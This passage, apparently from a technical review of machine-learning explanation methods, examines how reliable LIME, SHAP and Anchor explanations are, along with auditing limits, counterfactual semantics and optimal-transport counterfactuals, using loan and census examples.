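Narodytska and colleagues used the default settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so each count has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Precision is a ratio of two counts, so it could be wrong by a factor of 3.24 even if both counts are within their limits. A true precision of 0.65 could be estimated as 0.20.

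The errors are much smaller in practice. Narodytska and colleagues cite an observed error of 0.037 and found similar accuracy in their own preliminary tests of such ratios. With errors of that size, an estimate of 0.65 would mean a true value between about 0.60 and 0.70. Tan, Yang and colleagues have since verified the counter's guarantee in a proof assistant and developed certificates for individual runs (*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, 2024). This gives more reason to trust the guarantee, though it does not tighten the error bound.

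The experiment used 300 random test inputs from each of three datasets that the Anchor paper also used. With the usual threshold of 0.95, Anchor reported an average precision of more than 0.99. The table shows the average difference between the counted precision and Anchor's figure, first for all inputs that satisfy the rule, then for only those that differ from the focal point in at most half of the remaining features.

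| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Gap, all covered inputs | Gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| recidivism | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| lending | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The average rule therefore held for roughly 65% of covered inputs on *adult*, 74% on *recidivism* and 86% on *lending*. Among nearby inputs, the figures rise to about 79%, 78% and 91%. These are much lower than 99%. The solver audit, which used boosted trees, tested only whether each rule had a counterexample. It found one for nearly every Anchor rule on *recidivism*, whereas the average rule here held for about three quarters of the inputs it covered.

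Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchor's precision estimates can be unrealistically high. They treat their ratio as the quantity Anchor estimates, but the two are equal only if Anchor's perturbation distribution gives every input the same weight. With tabular data, Anchor samples from real rows instead. For Bessie's income rule, a count over the feature space would give "arrears" and "no arrears" equal weight and return 0.50 instead of 0.96, although Anchor's estimate is not wrong. The gaps in the table may combine this difference in weighting with estimation errors, and the experiment can't separate the two.

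Restricting the count to nearby inputs reduces this problem only slightly, because a neighbourhood contains far more inputs near its edge than near its centre. If a rule leaves ten features free and each has four possible values, about 75% of the inputs that differ from the original input in at most five of these features differ in exactly five. Most "nearby" inputs therefore change half of the free features, and many of these combinations may be rare or impossible.

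### Two tests of Anchor from 2025

More recent tests have the same problem with unrealistic inputs. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) used event logs from banking and IT support, including loan applications at a Dutch financial institution. Their networks predict the next step in a process. They ran Anchor on the first 200 cases of each of four test sets, with a limit of ten minutes per explanation, and tested each explanation by giving the features outside it uniformly random values.

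On three of the logs, between 9% and 17% of the explanations Anchor found in time were sufficient. On the fourth, 52% were sufficient, but Anchor finished in time for only 4% of predictions. Bassan and colleagues trained a network to produce its own explanations, and between 41% and 81% of these were sufficient, depending on the log and the settings.

The comparison favours Bassan and colleagues' network. Random values can put the third event of a process before the second, which never happens in a real log. Their method prevents this by including every event's position in the explanation, but Anchor's explanations can leave positions free to change, so some of Anchor's failures may come from impossible sequences. The percentages are also based only on whether each explanation is sufficient, so they don't show how often an insufficient one is wrong.

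In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for pairs of rules that support different predictions but can both apply to the same input. They found that Anchor does not prevent such overlaps. Each overlap violates coherence, so at least one of the two rules has a counterexample.

However, two rules about different features always overlap unless background knowledge excludes the combination. Siala and colleagues generated background knowledge that excludes only contradictions within one feature, such as a length that is both exactly 17 and greater than 30. The number of overlapping pairs is therefore a poor measure of how many real inputs are affected.

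### Estimates from real data

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz avoid hypothetical inputs by estimating consistency and sufficiency from a sample of real ones. Consistency concerns inputs that receive the same explanation, and sufficiency concerns all inputs that satisfy it. Their estimator for consistency is

(1/n) · Σ (sᵢ − 1) / (mᵢ − 1)

Here n is the size of the sample, mᵢ is the number of sampled inputs with the same explanation as input i, and sᵢ is the number of those that also have the same prediction. Both mᵢ and sᵢ include i, so the formula subtracts 1 from each. If five applicants, including Bessie and Clive, got the same letter and only Clive was declined, Bessie's term is 3/4. An input whose explanation is unique in the sample contributes 0. For sufficiency, mᵢ instead counts all the sampled inputs that satisfy the explanation.

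Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from *adult* that shows how far the two measures can differ. They asked Anchor to explain why a boosted-tree model predicted a low income for a 38-year-old farm worker. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule had three conditions: an education score of at most nine, no capital gains, and a census weight of at most 116,736. In the test data, Anchor gave exactly this rule for 53 people, and the model predicted a low income for all of them. But 1,690 people satisfied the rule, and the model predicted a high income for 35 of them.

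The rule's consistency is therefore 1.0 and its sufficiency 0.98. The 35 counterexamples are real census respondents, not combinations a solver constructed. One rule can't represent the whole dataset, but this rule's 2% error rate shows that a rule can meet Anchor's target on real data and still have counterexamples there.

Dasgupta and colleagues also ran LIME and found that it gave the same explanation for opposite predictions. On a classifier that outputs 1 if two numbers have the same sign, LIME gave (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) the same scores, 0.44 for the second number and none for the first.

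### Explanations that hardly ever repeat

The estimator works only if explanations recur in the sample. If an explanation applies to a share q of all inputs, the probability that none of the other n − 1 sampled inputs shares it is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. For a perfectly consistent explainer with 1,000 equally common explanations and a sample of 1,000 inputs, about 37% of the inputs would have no match, and the estimate would be about 0.63 instead of 1.

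Dasgupta and colleagues estimated consistency and sufficiency for decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true values were both 1. A few samples were enough for a tree with 64 leaves, but a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached even 0.9.

In a test on movie reviews, an explainer that highlights every word is perfectly consistent, but its estimated consistency was 0 because no two reviews were identical. On samples of 1,000 reviews, Anchor's estimates were 0.54 for consistency and 0.61 for sufficiency. An explainer that always highlights the first word got 0.37 and 0.48, and one that highlights the word with the largest weight in the model got 0.69 and 0.71. Anchor gave 0.44 distinct explanations per review, so up to 44% of reviews may have had an explanation that no other review shared. Its consistency estimate of 0.54 could therefore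 mean that reviews with the same explanation had the same prediction anywhere from 54% of the time, if every explanation was shared, to 96%, if 44% of reviews had an unshared one.

No estimator can reliably measure consistency from a finite sample when every explanation is unique. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by comparing two explainers on an infinite set of inputs, half of them in each class. The first gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. The second pairs each input with one from the opposite class and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost surely not include both members of any pair, so the two explainers look identical in the sample.

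Exact SHAP scores come close to this situation. In theory, SHAP's complete lists of scores are perfectly consistent, but their estimated consistency across six datasets was between 0 and 0.03. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore tried coarser versions too. One keeps only the names of the five features with the largest absolute scores and the signs of those scores. This is similar to what a reader takes from a chart, but without the features' values.

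| Dataset (classes) | SHAP: consistency | SHAP: distinct per input | LIME: consistency | LIME: distinct per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (2) | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Chess (17) | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Avila (12) | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Bank marketing (2) | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Adult (2) | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Covtype (7) | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

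The "distinct per input" columns give the number of different explanations divided by the number of inputs. (Dasgupta and colleagues describe this figure as the share of inputs with a unique explanation, but some of their consistency estimates are too high for that reading.) The share of inputs whose explanation matches no other input's can't be larger than this. On *Covtype*, a dataset about types of forest, at most 3% of inputs lacked a match under SHAP. Two inputs with the same five features and signs in their explanations therefore had different predictions more than half the time. On *adult*, this happened at most 11% of the time for SHAP and roughly 17% to 28% of the time for LIME. The *Heart* figures are not very informative, because most inputs may have had no match.

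These are the closest available measurements of how often LIME and SHAP give the same reasons for different predictions. They may overstate the problem for a letter that also states the feature values, because "Income counted in your favour" can be true of two people with very different incomes.

A high consistency score doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are good either. If a model predicts a low income for 87% of people, an explainer that gives everyone the same explanation has a consistency of 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. LIME's consistency on *adult* was also 0.77 when Dasgupta and colleagues rounded the scores in its explanations down to one decimal place, which left hardly any distinct explanations.

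Dasgupta and colleagues give no sufficiency estimates for LIME and SHAP, and *DISCRET* (2024) likewise reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

### How much data an outsider needs

An applicant, a journalist or a consumer group usually has no access to the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask what these outsiders could learn by pooling the predictions and explanations that individuals receive. Their auditor sees n randomly drawn inputs, with the prediction and explanation for each, and cannot choose further inputs to test.

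They represent an explanation of x as a region Rₓ around x and a simple classifier gₓ that is supposed to match the model f inside that region. For Anchor on numerical data, the region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and gₓ always gives the explained prediction. The error of an explanation is

local loss at x = Pr[ gₓ(z) ≠ f(z), given that z is in Rₓ ]

The auditor wants to know what share of explanations have a local loss of at least γ, for example 0.1. How hard this is to estimate depends on the locality λ, the probability of drawing an input from the smallest region. If a region contains one applicant in a million and 10,000 people pool their letters, the expected number of other letters from that region is 0.01, so there is almost certainly no other letter to compare the explanation with.

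One might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this cannot work in general. They construct classifiers for which a handful of inputs from a region carry no information about the quality of its explanation. For any auditor, there is a classifier and an explainer with simple, Anchor-like rules for which the audit fails with a probability of at least 1/3 whenever

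n ≤ c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small tolerances, the amount of data needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The paper also gives an auditing method that succeeds with a number of inputs proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't depend on λ. The lower bound describes the worst case. It shows that no method can guarantee success with less data, though some audits of small regions may still succeed.

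An explanation sometimes has to cover a very small region to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data on three concentric spheres of nearly equal radius, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the opposite class. A linear classifier can't follow the curved boundary across a large region. They prove that any explanation of a point on the outer sphere that consists of a ball and a linear classifier either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one input in a billion.

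Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that LIME and Anchor have similarly small regions on images, though they don't measure the regions. They consider Anchor auditable on tables with few features. The farm worker's rule supports this, since it covered about a tenth of the test data. SHAP falls outside their framework because its scores don't define a region.

They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. *ExpProof* (2025) offers a cryptographic alternative for LIME. The company commits to one model and proves, without revealing the model, that it computed each explanation by the agreed procedure. This would stop a company from inventing reasons, but LIME can still give the same explanation for opposite predictions, even when it is computed correctly.

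No published study seems to have counted how often a deployed system gives the same reason for opposite decisions. The measurements above come from models that researchers trained on public data. A lender could do the count from its own records by grouping past decisions by stated reason and checking which groups contain both approvals and refusals. It would also have to allow for chance differences in the stated reasons. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that rerunning SHAP on the same credit applicant with the same model can rank different features first, so two applicants might get different reasons in one run and the same reason in the next.

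## The argument from the semantics of counterfactuals

Solver checks and precision counts treat an explanation as a rule that should hold for every input with the named features. People often explain decisions differently. They might tell Clive, "If you had had no debts in arrears, the bank would have approved you." This is a counterfactual, a statement of what the model would have predicted if some feature had been different and the rest had been as similar as possible. It doesn't imply that everyone without arrears gets a loan. Asher and colleagues base a theory of explanation on such statements. An extended version of that work, *Counterfactual Models for Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, De Lara and colleagues, 2022), uses the theory to criticise LIME, SHAP and Anchor.

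### When a counterfactual is true

The theory starts from an account that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. Lewis imagined possible worlds, some more similar to the actual world than others. In the form given in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox*, "If A had been so, B would have been so" is true if

there is a world w where A holds, and B holds in every A-world that is at least as close to the actual world as w

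The statement also counts as true if A holds in no world. The definition is worded in this roundabout way to cover cases where there is always a closer A-world. This cannot happen with finitely many worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* point out, so the condition is then simply that B holds in all the closest A-worlds.

"If I had dropped this glass, it would have broken" is true on this account, provided the actual floor is hard. The glass might survive in a world with a soft floor or much weaker gravity, but such a world differs from the actual one more than dropping the glass requires.

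Asher and colleagues give three statements about a loan applicant that can all be true together:

- If I earned €100K, I would get the loan.
- If I earned €100K or more but had a conviction for serious financial fraud, I would not get it.
- If I earned €100K or more and had that conviction, but a court then overturned it and I received a medal, I would get it.

This can't happen with sound explanations. If an income of €100K guaranteed approval, a conviction could not change the outcome. The first counterfactual means only that €100K is enough while the applicant's other circumstances stay much as they are, and those circumstances don't include a conviction.

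### Inputs as possible worlds

Asher and colleagues apply Lewis's account to a classifier f by treating each input in the feature space as a world. "The applicant has arrears" is true at every input with that feature value, and "the bank approves" is true at every input that f classifies as approved. A distance between inputs replaces similarity between worlds. In the simplest version, all features are binary and the distance is the number of features on which two inputs differ.

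Let x be the focal point and π a prediction incompatible with f(x). Let A be a list of values for the features in a set T. Proposition 1 in the paper then links the counterfactual to a change in the input. "If A had been so, the prediction would have been π" is true at x exactly if there is a change Δ to the features in T for which

- A is true of the changed input Δ(x),
- f(Δ(x)) = π, and
- no other input with prediction π and the values in A is closer to x.

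In the binary case, the closest input that satisfies A is x with the features in T set to their new values and the rest unchanged. The counterfactual is true if f predicts π for that input, so checking it takes a single query and no access to the model's internals, whereas checking that a rule is sound can require a logic solver. Proposition 1 also covers other distances, if A excludes every input closer to x than the changed one.

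The third condition keeps the change small only for a given A. "If Clive had had no arrears and had been twenty years older, the bank would have approved him" is also true, although his age makes no difference. Asher and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of change, where no smaller part of the change is enough to produce π. With binary features and two classes, the sets of features altered by these stricter changes are exactly the contrastive explanations.

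### From a counterfactual to a guarantee

Asher and colleagues claim an advantage over LIME and Anchor because a counterfactual can be converted into a logically valid explanation. According to their Proposition 2, the conversion needs at most a linear number of calls to an NP oracle, an idealised logic solver that answers every query in one step.

The procedure starts from the changed input. For Clive, this is an applicant with his age and income but no arrears, whom the bank approves. The complete list of that applicant's values guarantees approval. Like XPlainer, the procedure then tries to remove each value in turn:

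1. Without the age, the other values still guarantee approval, so the age goes.
2. Without the income, they don't, because the bank declines low earners. The income stays.
3. Without the clean record, they don't either, so the record stays.

The result is "income of at least 50K and no arrears", which took three calls for three features.

This result validly explains why the changed input is approved, not why Clive was refused. His refusal has a different explanation, his arrears, which one could find by running the same procedure on his actual values, without a counterfactual. Proposition 2 is still useful for finding out what a counterfactual assumes. Clive's statement mentions only his debt, but the conversion shows that it also relies on his income.

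Sometimes no conversion is necessary. Asher and colleagues call a classifier nearly constant around x if, once a minimal change has altered the prediction, further changes never alter it again. The imagined bank is nearly constant around Bessie, because if she had a debt in arrears, the bank would decline her whatever else changed. With binary features, the antecedent of such a counterfactual is itself an abductive explanation of the other prediction, so "arrears" guarantees a refusal. The bank is not nearly constant around Clive, because clearing his debt would get him approved, but clearing it and cutting his income to 20K would get him declined again.

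Asher and colleagues count these reversals and suggest using the count to evaluate the model. If a model's prediction reverses many times as one moves away from an input, the model has not captured simple conditions for its predictions, perhaps because its designers chose poor features.

### The charge against LIME, SHAP and Anchor

In their 2022 article, Asher and colleagues object that methods such as LIME, SHAP and Anchor typically offer no analysis of how the stated features are connected to the prediction. In an abductive explanation, the features guarantee the prediction. In a counterfactual explanation, changing the features leads to another prediction while the rest stays as similar as possible.

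A reader who sees only "income between 50K and 70K" then has to infer how it relates to the bank's decision. According to the article, readers naturally treat the income as a premise from which the bank's approval follows. But an explainer may return the same features for two inputs with incompatible predictions, and the same premise cannot prove both. Asher and colleagues conclude that these methods in fact offer counterfactual explanations but omit the condition that other things stay equal. They add that people sometimes make matters worse by reading the results as valid for all inputs.

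The article is theoretical and reports no tests of its own. It relies on earlier work for the claim that the explanations are often unsound.

The charge of unsoundness doesn't apply equally to LIME, Anchor and SHAP. On tabular data, Anchor doesn't give the same rule for opposite predictions, and all three methods define how their output relates to the model's output. When a bank cuts a method's output down to a few feature values and calls them the reason, it leaves out these definitions, so the charge is strongest against the shortened list.

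The diagnosis that the methods offer incomplete counterfactuals also understates the problem, because adding "other things being equal" would not repair the explanations. In the alarm example, "not muted" has the largest absolute SHAP score for the alarm's silence. Read as a counterfactual, that score means that muting the alarm would have made it sound, which is false even if the sensors stay the same.

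### Why counterfactuals escape the clash

The exclusive-or classifier outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, so the same antecedent can lead to opposite predictions without contradiction.

| Focal point | Its prediction | Closest input with x₁ = 0 | Prediction there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

If x₁ had been 0, the prediction would have been 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the input (1, 0). These two counterfactuals have the same antecedent and opposite consequents, but they don't conflict, because they are about different focal points and x₂ stays at 1 in the first case and at 0 in the second.

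LIME and SHAP can each give "x₁ = 1" as the leading reason for both of these predictions. Written as rules, these reasons become "if x₁ = 1, then 0" and "if x₁ = 1, then 1", which contradict each other. The bare list of reasons omits the focal point, including its value of x₂.

Different people can even combine their counterfactuals. If one person knows that her input is (1, 1) and another knows that his is (1, 0), their two predictions and two counterfactuals together give the output for all four possible inputs, and so the whole classifier. If they had instead received two contradictory rules, they would have learned only that at least one was wrong.

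In the imagined bank, a counterfactual explanation could cite income alone for Bessie's approval but not for her friend Clive's rejection. Bessie would have been declined if her income had been low enough, but no change to Clive's income would get him approved while he has a debt in arrears.

Two people with opposite decisions can still receive very similar letters. In the exclusive-or case, both letters could read, "The decision would have been different if x₁ had been 0." Both would be true, but the recipients might be as puzzled as Bessie was. By comparing the letters, they could infer that some other feature matters, but the letters don't identify it.

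### What a true counterfactual can hide

Asher and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals leave out a great deal. They distinguish three gaps:

- **Deductive incompleteness:** the counterfactual doesn't state which other conditions have to stay the same, so the prediction doesn't follow from its antecedent alone.
- **Global incompleteness:** it doesn't give all the conditions under which the model makes that prediction.
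- **Local incompleteness:** other counterfactuals, with quite different antecedents, may be true of the same person.

The last gap makes it possible to hide discrimination. Suppose a bank approves men who earn at least €50K and women who earn at least €100K. A woman who earns €50K asks why the bank refused her, and it answers that she would have got the loan if she had earned €100K. It is also true that she would have got the loan on her present income if she had been a man, and the bank can choose which of the two statements to give her.

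Asher and colleagues call a prediction overdetermined at a focal point if at least two separate minimal changes would produce it. Here the prediction is "approved", and the two changes are a higher income and a different sex. They also define a biased dependency on a prejudicial factor P, such as a change of sex. The classifier has one if, for some other change Δ and some incompatible predictions η and π,

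f(x) = f(Δ(x)) = η and f(P(x)) = f(P(Δ(x))) = π

For the woman on €50K, Δ could be a raise of €10K. The bank would still refuse her, but it would approve a man at either income.

A sound abductive explanation of her refusal has to include both her sex and her income, because neither is sufficient for the refusal without the other. SHAP would also show that the refusal depends on both. If half of all applicants are women, half earn €50K and the rest earn €100K, and sex and income are independent, her sex and her income each score 0.375 for the refusal. In this case, a complete list of SHAP scores is more informative than one true counterfactual.

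Abductive explanations can hide the same bias when the bank approves an applicant. If all applicants earn at least €50K, "male" and "€100K" are each a sound explanation of why the bank approved a man who earns €100K. The bank could cite only his income, even though his sex alone would have been enough for approval.

A model can also depend on a protected characteristic that it never uses directly. In an example from the 2022 article, changing the race variable doesn't affect a bank's predictions, but changing diet or home address does, and both correlate strongly with race. The bank could defend itself with accurate comparisons between pairs of applicants who differ only in the race variable and get the same decision.

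A different difficulty arises when two features are each sufficient for the prediction, as with the OR classifier at (1, 1). No counterfactual about a single feature explains that prediction. Asher and colleagues recommend counterfactuals partly because Lewis linked them to causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now generally agree that the simple counterfactual analysis of causation is problematic and needs refinement.

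### Conditions for a fair and adequate explanation

Listing every true counterfactual would close the local gap, but a model with hundreds of features could have far too many for anyone to read. Asher and colleagues select among them by asking why the person wanted an explanation. On their view, she asks because her beliefs had not led her to expect the prediction. They call this mismatch her conundrum. A set of counterfactuals is a fair and adequate explanation if it meets three conditions:

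- **It corrects her mistake.** If she thought that €50K was enough, she should learn that €100K would have been.
- **It fills the gap in her beliefs.** If she thought that only income mattered, the set has to include a counterfactual that leaves her income alone and changes a feature she had ignored.
- **It discloses prejudicial factors.** The bank in the example has to tell her that a man on her salary would have got the loan.

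The changed inputs must also lie within some distance d of the focal point, because a drastically altered version of the applicant is a different case. Asher and colleagues give no general value for d, which they say depends on the person and on what the explainer believes about her.

Under the first two conditions, the right explanation depends on the reader. Two applicants with identical records and identical decisions may need different explanations if they had different expectations. This would violate Honegger's condition that identical inputs must have identical explanations. An automated system would also have to find out what each applicant believed, a problem Asher and colleagues leave to future work.

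The third condition doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and it is the one a bank has the most reason to evade. Asher and colleagues therefore model the exchange as a game between an applicant who wants a fair and adequate explanation and a bank that would rather not give her one. How quickly she can get it depends on which questions the bank has to answer.

If she can only ask for another counterfactual, the bank can keep returning true but irrelevant ones. In the worst case, she has to go through every change within distance d, and the number of changes grows exponentially. With 20 binary features, there are 21,699 ways to change between one and five of them.

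If she can also name a set of features and ask what would happen if they changed, she can direct the search. Asher and colleagues prove that finding the explanation is then complete for the class PLS (polynomial local search). Problems in this class involve improving a candidate solution step by step. Each step is easy to compute, but the number of steps may be very large, and no known method solves all such problems efficiently.

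Her best option is to challenge the bank by stating that some of her features should have been enough, for example, "My salary is sufficient for this loan." The rules require the bank to correct or complete that statement. If the bank answers honestly, it will say that her salary is sufficient for a man, which reveals the bias. The number of moves is then proportional to the number of counterfactuals in the explanation, not counting the time the model needs to compute its predictions.

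This favourable result depends on the rule that the bank must answer a challenge cooperatively. Without a regulator or court to enforce that rule, the bank could just answer that her salary was too low. The comparison is still useful to anyone drafting such rules, because it shows that a right to have a specific belief confirmed or corrected helps an applicant more than a right to further explanations of the bank's choosing.

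### The choice of distance

Lewis's account doesn't specify how to measure similarity. Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics*, writes that context makes some facts count for more than others when people order possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals. Attempts to use them to determine which particular counterfactuals are true have drawn intense criticism. The theory can therefore show that two counterfactuals are compatible without settling which one a bank should give.

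The choice of units alone can decide which counterfactual is nearest. Suppose an applicant could get a loan with €10,000 more income or with three more years in her job. If the distance adds up euros and years, the income change counts as 10,000 and the job change as 3, so the closest approved applicant has the longer employment. If income is measured in units of €10,000, the changes count as 1 and 3, and the closest approved applicant has the higher income. Both counterfactuals are true, but a program that returns only the nearest one would give her different advice depending on the units.

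There may also be several closest worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, Robert Stalnaker held that there is always exactly one closest world where the antecedent is true, and Lewis rejected this. The 2021 construction matches Stalnaker's view in practice, because each change produces a single altered input. So for any A and B, either "If A, then B" or "If A, then not B" must be true.

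In the 2022 article, Asher and colleagues find this implausible for changes that leave much open. If Nicholas earned €100K a year instead of €60K, he might still cycle to work on the same bicycle, or he might not. They therefore let a change lead to a set of inputs with probabilities attached, so one can say there is a 70% chance that he would still use the same bicycle.

### Unrealistic inputs and causal models

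Counting changed features treats them as independent, which they rarely are. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. Changing only his sex produces a woman with the same height and weight, who would be very unusual. Most people would not accept "If he were a woman, he would be 190 cm tall" as true.

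A smallest change to an input that changes its classification may also be an adversarial perturbation, which may mean nothing to a person. Asher and colleagues point out that such a perturbation explains the model but usually not the phenomenon the model is supposed to capture. They suggest requiring a path from the changed input to a real training example that the model classifies correctly, with the same prediction all along the path.

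Whether an unrealistic input is a defect depends on the question. If an applicant wants to know what the bank's model would return for an edited form, the edited form is the right input, even if it is unrealistic. She may instead want to know how the bank would have treated her had she been a man. In that case, other entries on the form would probably have been different too, so the answer requires some model of how sex relates to the other features.

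One option is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's structural causal models, in which equations specify how each feature depends on others and on unobserved background factors. De Lara and colleagues illustrate them with data on more than 20,000 American law students. The variable S is 0 for a Black student and 1 for a white one, and an existing model of these data assumes that

entrance-exam score = b₁ + w₁S + U₁
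earlier grade average = b₂ + w₂S + U₂

The b and w terms are constants estimated from the data, and U₁ and U₂ are background factors independent of S. For a Black student with exam score s, Pearl's method first infers the background factor, U₁ = s − b₁. It then sets S to 1 and recomputes the score with the same background factor, which gives s + w₁. The student's counterpart therefore has a different exam score and, for the same reason, a different grade average.

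This approach requires knowing the whole causal model, which De Lara and colleagues consider unrealistic. Several causal models can fit the same data but imply different counterfactuals. A causal model can also produce unrealistic inputs. In the law-school example, some counterparts had grade averages above the maximum of 4.0, because the linear equations don't impose that limit.

### Matching groups with optimal transport

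De Lara and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no causal model. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. To find counterparts for men, it looks for a map T that turns the distribution of men's features into that of women's and minimises the average of

‖x − T(x)‖²

The counterpart of a man with features x is then T(x). With a single feature, the map preserves rank, so a man taller than 90% of men gets a counterpart taller than 90% of women. With several features, the map accounts for how they are related, because matching the ranks of height and weight separately would produce combinations that are not typical of women.

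De Lara and colleagues estimated such a map from the body measurements of 247 men and 260 women. It maps Bob, a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, to a woman who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. The choice of counterfactual can change whether a model appears fair. Suppose a company hires only people who are at least 180 cm tall, regardless of sex. If only Bob's sex changed, he would still be hired, and the rule would appear neutral. But his counterpart under optimal transport is too short to be hired, so the rule now appears to disadvantage women.

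In the law-school data, optimal transport and the causal model gave similar counterparts where there were many students, though the transport map matched some outliers poorly. De Lara and colleagues prove that the two methods agree exactly for certain causal models, including common linear ones. For other causal models, the transport counterpart is only a plausible match. Many maps can turn one group's distribution into another's, and De Lara and colleagues concede that intuition and feasibility guide the choice among them.

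Optimal transport suits features with few values, such as sex. It needs a separate map for each pair of values, so 100 income bands would require 4,950 maps. It can therefore help a bank answer "What if I had been a man?" but is much less practical for "What if I had earned more?" Lenders are more likely to offer the second kind of counterfactual.

Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024) combine the two approaches in a method they call sequential transport. It adjusts one feature at a time, in an order that follows the causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. The method requires this graph as an input. Each step uses a one-dimensional map with an explicit formula, so the method can handle new individuals without repeating the whole calculation.

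## Whether the explanations predict what a changed input would do

LIME and SHAP return only scores, but people often infer counterfactuals from them. For example, an applicant who sees a large negative score for her income may conclude that earning more would improve her chances. Scores that reliably supported such conclusions would be useful even if the top-scoring features didn't guarantee the prediction. Checking whether the scores support these conclusions is therefore a fairer test of LIME and SHAP than checking soundness.

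### One SHAP score for a rising, a falling and a flat output

Suppose a bank calculates a credit score from income alone, on a scale where incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant has an income of 0.5. The bank might be using any of these three models, where z is the income:

- f(z) = z, which rises with income
- f(z) = 1 − z, which falls with income
- f(z) = 0.5, which ignores income

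All three models give the applicant an output of 0.5, which is also each model's average output. With a single feature, the SHAP score is the output minus the average, so income scores 0 each time. Neither the score nor the prediction shows whether a higher income would help, hurt or make no difference.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is not limited to special cases. Their theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

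- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(z)], as SHAP's do.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then feature j gets the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the focal point. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up as the theorem requires, and Anchor returns no scores, so the theorem covers neither.

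The theorem treats the reader as someone who has to choose between two hypotheses about the model. Each describes how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ and the other features stay fixed. One hypothesis might be that the output rises and the other that it falls. The reader may use any decision rule, but it has to rely on the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Both refer to the least favourable model in the class. The result is

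specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives the right answer, on average, in half the cases where the model's output rises and half the cases where it doesn't, so the two rates add up to 1. Always answering "it rises" gives rates of 1 and 0, which also add up to 1. No rule based on SHAP scores can guarantee a higher sum.

The theorem needs two assumptions. Some of the inputs that SHAP averages over must have values of feature j more than δ away from the focal point's value. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't. In a linear model with independent features, a SHAP score is the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a reader can recover the slope unless the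 two are equal, as in the example above.

The proof constructs a model with any desired local behaviour and any desired score. The model uses only feature j and follows the chosen behaviour near the focal point. By linearity and completeness, the other features score 0 and feature j scores the output at the focal point minus the average output. Changing the outputs further from that point shifts the average, and so the score, without changing the local behaviour. In the income example, lowering all three models' outputs by 0.25 on average for incomes below 0.4 and above 0.6 lowers each overall average by 0.2. Income then scores +0.2 in all three models, whether the output near the applicant rises, falls or stays flat.

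The theorem also matters for interpreting scores close to zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to criteria that are either on or off, because it requires features with more than a few values. But the decision tree with a zero score for x₁ showed that this interpretation is unsafe for binary features too.

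### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examine whether SHAP does better on average. They take the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the SHAP score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. They find that the two signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time.

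For example, when n = 2 and the baseline inputs have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. The printed result puts no condition on the baseline's average, but it needs one, because with an average of 0.7 and the same average square, the signs differ only about 8% of the time.

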